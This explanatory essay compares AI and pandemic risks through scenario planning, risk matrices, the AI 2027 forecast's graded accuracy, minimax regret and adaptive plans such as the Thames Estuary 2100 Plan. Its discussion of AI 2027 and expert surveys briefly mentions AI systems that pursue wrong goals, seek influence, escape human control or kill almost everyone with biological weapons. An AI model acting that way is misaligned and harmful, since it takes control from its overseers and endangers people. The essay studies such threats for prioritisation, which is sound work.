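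Thorstad also describes a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable", which *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* applies to nuclear war. People first argue that a war could cause extinction through famine. When closer study lowers the estimated risk, they turn to mechanisms that are harder to study, such as the effect of a war on the values that later guide advanced AI. This pattern is a fair reason for suspicion, but a mechanism isn't unlikely just because it's hard to study. Funders could guard against the pattern by writing down, before the research starts, which mechanism justifies the priority and what finding would lower that priority.

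The usual reply to the argument about constant risk is that we live in a "time of perils". New technologies have made this period unusually dangerous, but if humanity learns to control them, the risk could fall and stay low for a very long time. Ord holds a view of this kind. Suppose that if humanity survives this century, there is a 1% chance that a million safe centuries will follow. Removing a 1 in 6 risk now would then add about 1,700 expected centuries instead of one. This restores the case for prioritising the long term, but it again relies on a small probability of a vast future, and it requires an explanation of why the risk would fall so far and never return. Without that explanation, malaria nets move up relative to preventing extinction from either AI or a pandemic, but the ranking of those two risks against each other stays the same, because either extinction would deprive humanity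 of the same shorter future.

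## Building scenarios and comparing risks with them

Whether AI or pandemics ranked higher in a cause ranking depended on whose estimates were used, how much money each problem already received and which catastrophes were counted. Many of these inputs depend on developments over the next ten or twenty years that nobody can forecast well. Scenario planners instead test each plan against several ways those developments could go.

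Corin Katzke argues for building scenarios about AI in a post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Katzke points out that forecasters have no close precedent for advanced AI. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, Metaculus forecasts only narrowly beat chance, though they did better on a different set of AI questions. Katzke wants scenarios to complement forecasts. If a plan works in some scenarios and fails in others, planners at least know what they need to forecast.

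### The common procedure

Most introductions to scenario planning teach a method that crosses two uncertainties to make four futures. Global Business Network, a consulting firm whose founders included former Shell planners, made it popular in the 1990s. Suppose that a foundation has $200 million to spend over ten years on AI risk, biological risk or both. It would go through six steps:

1. State the decision. The foundation has to divide the money between AI safety research and protection against pandemics, and it can't easily move specialist staff from one to the other later. A vaguer question, such as what will happen with AI, would give it no way to tell which facts matter.
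2. List the driving forces, which are developments outside the foundation's control that could change where its money does the most good. Here they might include the speed of AI progress, how much AI systems help unskilled people make pathogens, whether companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are buying, government spending on vaccines, and the price of making DNA.
3. Sort the forces by importance and uncertainty. A fall in the price of making DNA matters a lot but is close to certain, so it belongs in every scenario. Forces that would hardly affect the decision drop out.
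4. Cross two of the forces that are both important and uncertain. The foundation might choose the speed of AI progress and the strength of biological safeguards, such as checks on DNA orders, vaccines and disease monitoring. The two shouldn't be closely linked. If it had crossed AI progress with the help AI gives to attackers, slow progress with a great deal of help would have been nearly impossible, leaving only three usable futures.
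5. Write a story for each future that explains how the world got there. With fast progress and weak safeguards, companies might release far more capable models within three years while legislators let a bill on DNA orders die because nobody has yet carried out an attack. If nobody can write a believable story, the combination probably doesn't make sense.
6. Test the plans by asking what each would achieve in each future.

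With invented scores from 0 to 10 for the good done, the last step might give:

| Plan | Fast AI, strong safeguards | Fast AI, weak safeguards | Slow AI, strong safeguards | Slow AI, weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| All to pandemic protection | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Half to each | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

AI safety ranks above pandemic protection in three of the four futures. Pandemic protection ranks higher only in the fourth, where AI progress is slow and biological safeguards are weak. To rank the two risks, the foundation therefore mainly needs to decide how much weight to give that fourth future, rather than forecast everything on its list. But no plan is best in all four futures, and the rules for choosing a plan when that happens can give different answers.

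The scores need a definition of success. Katzke suggests judging plans by both "threat models", which describe how an existential catastrophe could happen, and "theories of victory", which describe how humanity could avoid one. Theories of victory may be more useful, because planning to reach one outcome is easier than planning to avoid many. A good theory of victory should also keep reducing the risk, since even a low constant risk adds up over time. Katzke adds that the plan that most reduces AI risk may not most reduce existential risk overall, because AI could help with other dangers. In the first two columns of the table, for instance, fast AI progress might also speed up vaccine design.

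Outside experts could supply the scores. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the probability that various AI risks would cause each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over five years under two scenarios. They did this for ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and privacy. Only 163 of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey, and others nominated themselves, so people who worry about AI may be overrepresented.

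Organisations often look for "no-regret moves", actions that would be worthwhile in every future. A series that complements the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) contains two sets of four futures for the economy in 2030. One set is built on geopolitics and technology, and the other on AI and the supply of skilled workers. Both include no-regret moves and indicators to watch.

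### When two dimensions are too few

The foundation's grid leaves out how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If it is easy, companies may manage it without the foundation's money. If it is impossible, research grants will achieve little except to show this. A different pair of dimensions could therefore have produced a different ranking, and the procedure doesn't determine which pair is right.

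Planners can add more dimensions, or more values for each dimension. The AI company Anthropic has described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for the difficulty of making AI safe. The economist Anton Korinek has described three for the arrival of AGI: in about five years, in about twenty, or business as usual. Katzke combines the two sets into nine scenarios and points out that the dimensions can interact, which planners would miss if they studied each one separately. For example, someone might generally prefer AGI to come later, but want its benefits sooner if making it safe turned out to be easy.

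People can reason through every combination of about four to six parameters at most. In a study of European competition law under different courses of AI development, Hua and Belfield used parameters with 486 possible combinations. They ended up assessing the law against one parameter at a time, with one exception, and so lost most of the information about how the parameters interact.

*Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) builds scenarios from 14 parameters, including the speed of the transition to high-level AI, who leads development, the intensity of international competition and the technical approach to safety. The parameters have 47 possible values in total, which make 15,116,544 combinations.

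To reduce them to a usable number, they used general morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s. Analysts list the values of each parameter, compare values two at a time and rule out pairs that can't occur together. Suppose that AI progress can be slow, steady or fast, that the leader can be one company, several companies or a government, and that the best models can be open or closed to the public. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. If a government would never lead while progress is slow, two combinations are ruled out. If a government would never open its models, three are ruled out, but one of these was already excluded, so 14 remain. Checking pairs takes far less work than checking every combination when there are many parameters and values. With 47 values there are at most 47 × 46 / 2 = 1,081 pairs to check, compared with 15 million combinations.

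Kilian and colleagues surveyed public- and private-sector experts and used their answers to work out which values went together. They found four clusters, which they named "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence" and turned into short stories. The experts were unsure about a single powerful AI agent but more confident that there would be many interacting AI systems. They were also increasingly worried about AI systems that have the wrong goals or try to gain influence.

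Katzke objects that the clusters describe what experts expect, so they predict the future only as well as the experts do. AI researchers have given inconsistent dates for full automation, which is a reason to doubt their predictions. The clusters are also likely to leave out surprising futures, because the method looks for common answers and few experts will have described such futures. This is a drawback for planners, since preparing for surprises is one of the main reasons to write scenarios.

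Clarke and colleagues mapped 26 parameters in a diagram that shows how each affects the others and the probability of an existential catastrophe. A planner can then represent a policy as a change to one parameter and trace its effects. But the result depends on getting the diagram right in advance, and Katzke doubts that anyone can do that for a process with no precedent.

### The reasonable worst case

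Governments usually compare risks much more simply, by writing one scenario for each risk and placing it on a grid of likelihood against impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of an internal assessment that does this for the whole country. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

Officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains that officials might otherwise compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. Health officials used the same method for the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025).

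Each scenario gets a likelihood score from 1 (a chance below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%). It also gets an impact score from 1 to 5, based on its most severe consequences for areas such as human welfare, essential services and the economy. The scenario for "disease X", a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, assumes that up to half the population falls ill. Officials give it a 5–25% chance in the next five years and rate its impact as catastrophic.

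Water infrastructure failure is in the same cell as disease X, and the grid doesn't show which is worse. Another cell contains flooding, heatwaves and a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve the UK or its allies. Grouping these risks makes some sense in a register of harm to the UK and its interests, but the grid would be a poor guide for a funder concerned with the whole world.

The grid doesn't include the comparison the foundation needs, because the government treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous long-term challenge, and assesses it by a separate method. Asked in a parliamentary question in February 2026 whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the 2025 register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk. Officials must show how chronic risks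 worsen the acute ones, so the danger of an AI-assisted pandemic could appear in the pandemic entry, but sudden loss of control over an AI system has no obvious place.

Officials also score likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two for deliberate attacks, because threats from people change faster. The different periods can distort comparisons, although according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes an earlier edition, the shared scale allows like-for-like comparison. An attack with a steady 15% chance every two years has about a 33% chance over five years (1 − 0.85^2.5). It would score 4 for likelihood based on its two-year chance, while an accident with the same 33% chance over five years would score 5. A natural pandemic could therefore appear more likely than an engineered one only because officials used a longer period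 for it.

The choice of the single scenario matters even more. In the 2017 register, the scenario for emerging infectious diseases had several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths, while the one for pandemic influenza had hundreds of thousands of deaths. COVID-19 was an emerging infectious disease, but it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases. Leaving out highly unlikely extremes is sensible when planning hospital capacity, but it removes the events that people who study human extinction care about.

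### How a grid can reverse the order

Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that grids of this kind can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks probably get the highest rating for frequency, but an ounce counts as a negligible spill, so the first machine's overall score is medium and the second's is high. Yet the first machine loses 840 ounces (5 × 24 × 7), or 52.5 pounds, in a week, more than five times as much as the second.

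The errors can also be systematic. Let frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, with anything below 0.5 counting as low, and let the size of a risk be frequency times severity. A risk that is low on both scales gets a low rating, and a risk that is high on only one gets a medium rating. Now suppose that worse events are rarer, so that frequency is always 0.75 minus severity:

| Risk | Frequency | Severity | True size | Rating |
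|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| B | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.14 | Low |
| C | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |

In this example, every risk the grid rates medium is smaller than every risk it rates low, so using the grid to choose between them would be worse than tossing a coin. The example assumes that worse events are rarer, which is realistic for catastrophes.

A related mistake could arise at the top of a scale like the UK register's. Suppose the highest impact band starts at 1,000 deaths. An accident with a 6% chance of killing 2,000 people scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A pandemic with a 4% chance of killing 2 million scores 3 for likelihood and also 5 for impact, so it looks less serious. But the expected deaths are 120 for the accident and 80,000 for the pandemic.

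No choice of boundaries completely removes the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. On a graph of probability against impact, points with equal risk lie on a downward curve, but cells have horizontal and vertical sides, so a cell nearly always contains both larger and smaller risks. To avoid at least the worst errors, Cox required that every red risk be larger than every green one, that a small increase in probability and impact never take a risk straight from green to red, and that equal risks share a colour as far as possible at the two extremes. Only one scheme meets these requirements for a grid with three rows, three columns and three colours. Its only red cell is in the corner for the highest probability and impact, and the whole row for the lowest probability is green, so a disaster in that row gets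 the lowest priority however severe it is. That would be a serious mistake for extinction risks, which may have a low probability but are far more severe than the top of the scale.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the theory on infections from blood transfusions in Canada, where the more severe infections were rarer. Their grid put the real infections in the right order between categories, although risks within the lowest category differed by a factor of up to 1,000. They found a reversal only after adding invented infections that fitted the general pattern. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, came out as medium, while a real virus with a risk of at least 3 came out as low. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that grids should inform decisions but not determine them. Krisper would replace grids with ranges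 of actual probabilities and losses.

People also misread grids. In *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that members of the public who used a standard grid correctly judged which risk was worse in 7 out of 18 comparisons. On a redesigned grid, with cells that grow as the risk increases, they got 11 right. The government used that design in its 2020 register. In other tests, people preferred reductions that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour, and this preference was strongest among the most numerate participants. A department that has to show progress would be tempted to do the same, since a smaller reduction that crosses a boundary looks better than a larger one that doesn't.

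### One detailed story: AI 2027

Some writers describe a single future in great detail. The best-known example for AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published on 3 April 2025. In it, AI companies automate more and more of their own research, and the leading company has a fully self-improving system by the middle of 2027. The story then splits into two endings. In one, AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons, so it is a mixed case of the kind Cooke describes.

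A single scenario with dates and numbers is easier to check than a set of four futures, which can cover almost anything that happens. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), an outside check, appeared that July, when about 13% of the time until the scenario's predicted self-improving system had passed. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, first graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It compared the actual speed of change with the predicted speed for each measurable prediction, and estimated overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

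Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading company in the story was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors judged the actual lead to be two months at most.

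The overall figure also depends on how the authors averaged the 15 predictions. Seven of them concerned computing power, which had grown roughly on schedule. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred to average by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate, which gives roughly 65%. The result can also depend on which version of a prediction is used. The length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete had grown at 0.66 times the pace on the graph they first published, but that graph contained an error. The growth was 1.04 times the pace that their model had actually implied.

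The scenario has AI progress from fully automated programming to superintelligence between the start and end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

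They graded the story again in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. At 75%, the leading company would, by mid-2027, have AI that it valued more than all its human programmers. This grade isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because they had dropped some of the older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores. They thought the story's account of early 2026 had held up very well but called its account of mid-2026 more of a miss. In the story, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a high priority, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened.

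That miss shows a weakness of grading by pace, which assumes that the world is following the scenario's path, only faster or slower. No multiplier can represent a country that makes a different choice. The early predictions also provide little evidence about whether a catastrophe will follow, which matters most for ranking risks. Sales and test scores could match the scenario exactly while AI systems remained under human control, or they could fall far behind it before a disaster that isn't in the scenario.

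### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

The best-known argument over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios took place among climate scientists in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, grouped into four families by whether societies put economic growth or the environment first and whether the world became more global or more regional. It assigned none of them a probability. When the panel ran a selection of the scenarios through climate models, it projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100.

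The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers had no way to tell whether 5.8°C was a serious prospect or barely possible, and would make up their own probabilities. A reader who assumed that all temperatures in the range were equally likely would put the chance of warming above 4.9°C at 20%, but Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper put it at 5% that same year, after treating the emissions scenarios as equally likely and adding the uncertainties in climate models.

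Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements. Emissions depend on political and technical choices that people haven't made yet, and no experiment can show how likely those choices are. They feared that experts' guesses would hide the uncertainty behind respectable-looking numbers.

Many corporate planners also want scenarios only to be plausible, without probabilities attached. Managers who learn that one scenario has a 60% chance tend to plan for that one and ignore the rest, which defeats the purpose of having several. A detailed story also has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of happening, and few stories about AI have steps that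 likely.

Extra detail often makes a scenario seem more likely to readers, although it can't raise the actual probability. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Their answers averaged 0.14%. A second group, asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break, averaged 0.47%. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because every case of it is also a case of the first, but the invasion supplied a reason for the break. Answers to the AI Impacts survey's questions about extinction showed the same pattern. So a story like *AI 2027* may make its readers overestimate the risk, even if it was meant only to show what a fast transition would look like.

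Leaving out probabilities doesn't solve this problem, because readers supply their own. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that many studies had presented the highest of a newer set of emissions scenarios as "business as usual", although it had become increasingly unlikely. Similarly, if the foundation used its invented table to do the most good on average and gave everything to AI safety rather than pandemic protection, it would be acting as if the future with slow AI and weak safeguards had a probability of at most 54%.

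Planners can resolve much of the disagreement by separating the stories from the futures they illustrate. "Fast AI progress and weak safeguards" covers an enormous number of possible histories. The story about the failed bill on DNA orders is just one of them and doesn't need a probability. If the foundation defines "fast" and "weak" precisely, exactly one of its four futures must occur, so it can give them probabilities that add up to 100%. Forecasters can then attempt questions about AI progress and safeguards instead of an unanswerable question about a story. This doesn't answer Grübler and Nakićenović's objection that nobody has a good basis for the numbers.

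### Whether scenario exercises improve judgement

Experiments confirm that imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the chances of the candidate it had imagined winning higher than the other group did. A planning team that spends two days on one disaster can expect that disaster to seem more likely too.

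Using several scenarios is supposed to prevent this, but it can lead people to assign too much probability to too many outcomes. After Tetlock asked experts on Canada and Japan to work through scenarios for those countries, the probabilities they gave added up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were the most affected because they could see how almost any story might come true.

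Other results are more favourable. Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building scenarios. This is usually an improvement, since most people's ranges are far too narrow, but telling people that might also have led them to widen their ranges. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported that students who did a scenario exercise were less influenced by whether a business choice was described as a gain or a loss.

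In the study closest to the foundation's problem, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) had transport experts judge long-term investments in their own field before and after using scenarios. Working with several scenarios didn't make the experts less confident. A single scenario raised or lowered their opinion of an investment depending on how well the investment did in that scenario, so whoever writes the scenario can influence the choice. But after using several scenarios, the experts tended to favour more flexible investments.

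None of these experiments measured whether the plans turned out better years later, and none concerned global catastrophes. The evidence supports using scenarios to find flexible plans and to make people less sure of a single forecast, but not to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. If the foundation also wants probabilities, it should collect them before anyone writes the stories and again afterwards, and check both times that the probabilities of the four futures add up to 100%.

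## Choosing plans for long horizons without agreed probabilities

The foundation from the scenario exercise has $200 million to spend, and no plan is best in every future. If its directors agreed on the probabilities, they could calculate each plan's expected value and choose the plan with the highest. If they can't agree, they can still compare the plans by checking which would do reasonably well in most futures and which could be changed later.

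### Robust decision making

Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described robust decision making in a 2003 book that includes RAND's *A History of Thinking About the Future*. In their sense, a robust plan performs "well enough" across a wide range of plausible futures, even if some other plan would do better in each of them. Analysts usually predict the future first and then recommend the best response to it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe running this analysis backwards, in a cycle of four steps:

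1. The people who have to decide agree on their goals, the plans to compare and the facts they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. Each run shows how one plan does in one future.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate a plan's failures from its successes.
4. The group weighs possible fixes against their costs, revises the plans and goes round again until it settles on one.

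People can do this in their heads for simple problems. But the psychologist Gary Klein, whom the 2003 book cites, found that mental simulations usually contain no more than three key variables and six steps.

A water agency's plan shows what the third step can add. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale supplier in Southern California, adopted a long-range plan that didn't consider climate change. RAND researchers later tested the plan in 200 futures, varying six uncertain factors. They counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. It failed in 120 of the 200 futures. High costs came from three conditions occurring together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less water soaking into the ground, and unexpectedly large effects of climate change on imported water.

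The researchers then kept the same early investments but checked the gap between supply and demand every five years, adding measures if the gap passed a preset limit. That alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose this version with more recycling and storage of surplus water, which left 25 failures. A larger package would have removed nearly all of them but would have been harder to carry out.

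These failures occur in a model, so the fall from 120 to 25 is only as informative as the model. Water engineers have good models of rivers and aquifers, but no comparable model connects a grant for AI safety or vaccines to a change in the risk of catastrophe. The foundation would have to guess most of the numbers, and testing a thousand combinations would not make those guesses more accurate. The tests could still show which guesses its choice depends on.

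### Regret

In a given future, a plan's regret is the gap between what it achieves and what the best available plan would have achieved:

regret = best payoff in that future − payoff of the plan.

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to find each plan's largest regret and choose the plan for which that number is smallest. Suppose the foundation reduces its futures to three, with these invented payoffs and the regrets in brackets:

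| Plan | High AI risk | High biological risk | Slow change | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to AI | 100 (0) | 10 (70) | 10 (15) | 70 |
| All to biology | 15 (85) | 80 (0) | 20 (5) | 85 |
| Split | 65 (35) | 55 (25) | 25 (0) | 35 |

If biological risk is high, the best plan achieves 80 and the all-AI plan achieves 10, so the all-AI plan's regret is 70. The split has the smallest maximum regret, 35, so the minimax-regret rule selects it, even though it achieves the most only if change is slow.

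A more pessimistic rule is to choose the plan whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs here are 10, 15 and 25, so the split wins again. But the two rules can lead to different choices when some futures are hopeless. If we add a future in which all-biology achieves 1 and the other plans achieve 0, all-biology wins under the pessimistic rule because of a single point in a future that the foundation can barely affect. The split still wins under minimax regret, because the regrets in that future are only 0 or 1. This matters for catastrophic risks, since a future in which disaster is unavoidable shouldn't determine how anyone spends money.

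Military planners face a similar choice. In *Setting Global Defense Strategy in the Face of Uncertainty*, Gompert, Davis and colleagues (2008) compared three American defence strategies. Two were designed mainly to counter terrorism, one relying on US ground forces and the other on help for local forces. The third took the rise of China as the main threat. They wanted leaders to compare the strategies side by side before adopting one, and suggested that the result might be a hybrid with no unacceptable shortfalls. They called their scores purely notional, so the exercise illustrates the method but doesn't show that a hybrid would have served the country better.

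### Robust choice and expected value compared

Let *p* be the probability of the future with high AI risk, and suppose that the directors consider high biological risk twice as likely as slow change. The expected values are then:

all-AI: 100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 90*p*

all-biology: 15*p* + (80 × 2/3 + 20 × 1/3)(1 − *p*) = 60 − 45*p*

split: 65*p* + (55 × 2/3 + 25 × 1/3)(1 − *p*) = 45 + 20*p*

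All-AI beats the split when 10 + 90*p* is more than 45 + 20*p*, which is true when *p* is above 0.5. All-biology beats the split when *p* is below 15/65, or about 0.23. The split is best when *p* is between those two values.

| *p* | All to AI | All to biology | Split | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 55.5 | 47 | All to biology |
| 20% | 28 | 51 | 49 | All to biology |
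| 40% | 46 | 42 | 53 | Split |
| 60% | 64 | 33 | 57 | All to AI |
| 80% | 82 | 24 | 61 | All to AI |

Minimax regret selects the split in every row. Someone who is right to believe that *p* is 80% gives up 21 points of expected value by following this rule, about a quarter of what all-AI would achieve. That is a large loss to accept for protection against a mistake that the person has good reason to think unlikely, so if the directors have well-founded probabilities, they should use them.

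The case for the split is stronger when the directors disagree. If one thinks *p* is 25% and another 45%, both will choose the split, so they don't need to agree on *p*. If one says 10% and the other 80%, each prefers a different plan, but the split is second best for both. By their own estimates, it falls 8.5 and 21 points short of their preferred plans, whereas the other's favourite falls 36.5 and 58 points short. They would also choose the split if they averaged their probabilities to 45% and maximised expected value. The two approaches conflict mainly when someone is confident of a probability outside the middle range.

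The middle range depends on the assumption that biological risk is twice as likely as slow change. If the two are equally likely, the split is best when *p* is between about 17% and 46%. RAND's 2003 book recommends that anyone who uses probabilities check in this way how different they would have to be to change the conclusion.

RAND analysts applied such a check when the US Congress had to decide in 2007 whether to renew a guarantee protecting insurers against losses from very large terrorist attacks, which it had introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. Whether renewal would save taxpayers money depended mostly on two of them: how likely an attack causing over $40 billion in losses was, and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners.

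Renewal saved money over a wide range of both. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that renewal would cost money because they assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any other assumption would have reversed that conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but they are judging RAND's own work, and Congress might have renewed the guarantee anyway.

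### Objections to robust choice

Critics can object that the choice of futures hides probabilities. If the foundation leaves out the future with high biological risk, all-AI has a maximum regret of 15 and is chosen. Leaving that future out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Including a far-fetched future can distort the choice just as badly. If someone adds a future in which only an all-out effort prevents an AI catastrophe, with payoffs of 200 for all-AI, 0 for all-biology and 80 for the split, the split's maximum regret rises to 120. The rule then chooses all-AI, with a maximum regret of 70, whether the new future has a probability of 30% or one in a billion. So the directors still have to make a yes-or-no judgment about whether that future is likely enough to include.

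Counting failures, as the water agency did, has a milder version of the same problem. Failing in 25 of 200 futures means a 12.5% chance of failure only if all 200 are equally likely.

RAND's 2003 book treats leaving out an important future as the worse mistake, so it advises analysts to include doubtful ones, examine any that decide the result and remove those that prove implausible. It suggests using probabilities late in the analysis, when only a few uncertainties still matter. Suppose the directors give high AI risk a 40% probability among the original three futures. All-AI would then have a higher expected value than the split only if the new future had a probability above about 5.5%. The directors may be able to agree on whether it does, even if none of them could name its exact probability. This seems enough to defend robust decision making as a whole, but not to justify applying minimax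 regret automatically.

Regret also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose a director proposes a crash vaccine programme that would achieve 150 if biological risk is high and nothing otherwise:

| Plan | Maximum regret before | Maximum regret after |
|---|---|---|
| All to AI | 70 | 140 |
| All to biology | 85 | 85 |
| Split | 35 | 95 |
| Crash vaccine programme | – | 100 |

The foundation rejects the crash programme, but considering it changes the foundation's choice from the split to all-biology, even though neither of those plans has changed. This can't happen with expected value, because adding a plan doesn't change the order of the others. A director who wanted more money for biology could exploit the rule by proposing plans that nobody intends to carry out.

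The foundation could limit the list to plans it could actually carry out, or it could set fixed standards. If it requires a payoff of at least 20 in every future, only the split qualifies, and adding plans to the list can't change that. The standard is then open to argument, since all-biology would also qualify if the minimum were 15. In a presentation for Chesapeake STAC (2016), a scientific committee that advises on the Chesapeake Bay, only one measure of robustness led to a plan that met all the chosen standards, and that measure applied several standards at once. The presentation also included a warning that choosing from a list drawn up in advance can favour the status quo.

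Splitting may also waste money. In the original table, half the budget does more than half the good in each of the two dangerous futures, as it would if returns diminished. If returns were constant, the split would achieve the average of the other two plans: 57.5, 45 and 15. Its maximum regret would be 42.5, still the lowest of the three. But whatever probabilities the foundation held, the split's expected value would be the average of the other two plans' expected values. Unless those were equal, the foundation would give up some expected value by not choosing the better plan. Dividing money between worldviews, as Coefficient Giving does, can lose expected value in the same way.

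Splitting is worse still if half the budget is too little to keep a strong team in either field. Suppose the split then achieves only 25, 20 and 5. Its maximum regret is 75, and all-AI has the lowest maximum regret, at 70. So minimax regret doesn't always favour splitting, provided that the payoffs reflect how much less effective small programmes are. A small funder also has less reason to hedge than a government. If other donors already cover biology, the world's projects can be balanced overall without each donor balancing its own.

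### Plans with conditions for switching

The comparison so far assumes that the foundation chooses one plan and keeps it. Suppose instead that it spends half the money on the split plan over the first five years, then learns which future it is in and spends the rest on the best plan for that future. If each period contributes half of the total payoff, the payoff is 82.5 with high AI risk, 67.5 with high biological risk and 25 with slow change. The maximum regret falls from 35 to 17.5. With the two-to-one assumption, this plan also has the highest expected value when *p* is anywhere from about 9% to 71%, compared with 23% to 50% for the fixed split, so people with very different estimates of *p* can prefer it.

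The gain depends on learning in time and being able to act on the new information. If the foundation needs five years to retrain or replace its AI staff, finding out in the fifth year that biological risk is high doesn't help it.

Assumption-based planning is a way to prepare an existing plan for such changes. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed it in work for the US Army. Planners start by listing the assumptions that the plan can't do without, and then ask which of them could fail within the planning horizon. If the foundation puts everything into AI safety, it may be assuming that governments will keep paying for vaccines and disease monitoring. For each vulnerable assumption, the planners prepare three things:

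- A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold. The foundation could pay for advocacy that protects the vaccine budget.
- A hedging action reduces the damage if the assumption fails. The foundation could keep two biologists on its staff, so that it wouldn't have to start from nothing.
- A signpost is an observation that warns planners to reconsider. A cut in the vaccine budget would be one. How to select such signals is a problem of its own.

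The method takes few resources and needs no computer model, but it is limited because people have trouble listing assumptions they don't know they are making.

Adaptive pathways lay out several sequences of actions in advance, along with the conditions for switching between them. A good set begins with steps that are useful on every pathway, so planners can postpone the expensive choice until they know more.

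### The Thames Estuary plan

The best-known working example is the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, which the Environment Agency, England's flood defence body, published with its partners in 2012. It covers 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, closes when a dangerous tide is coming. Walls upstream hold back ordinary high tides, and those downstream must also withstand storm tides.

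Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, so engineers could easily build too little or too much. *An adaptation pathway in action* (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021) describes the plan's pathways for more than 4 metres of sea-level rise and gives the values that trigger each step. A "1-in-1,000 level" is the height that the water has a 0.1% chance of reaching in any year.

| Trigger | Work to finish before then | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline since 2023 |
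|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-1,000 level at Southend above 5.24 metres | Raise downstream walls by 0.3 or 0.6 metres | 2040 | 2040 |
| Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise upstream walls by 0.5 metres | 2065 | 2050 |
| 1-in-1,000 level at the Barrier above 6.5 metres | Improve or replace the Barrier and raise downstream walls by another 1 to 1.5 metres | 2070 | 2070 |

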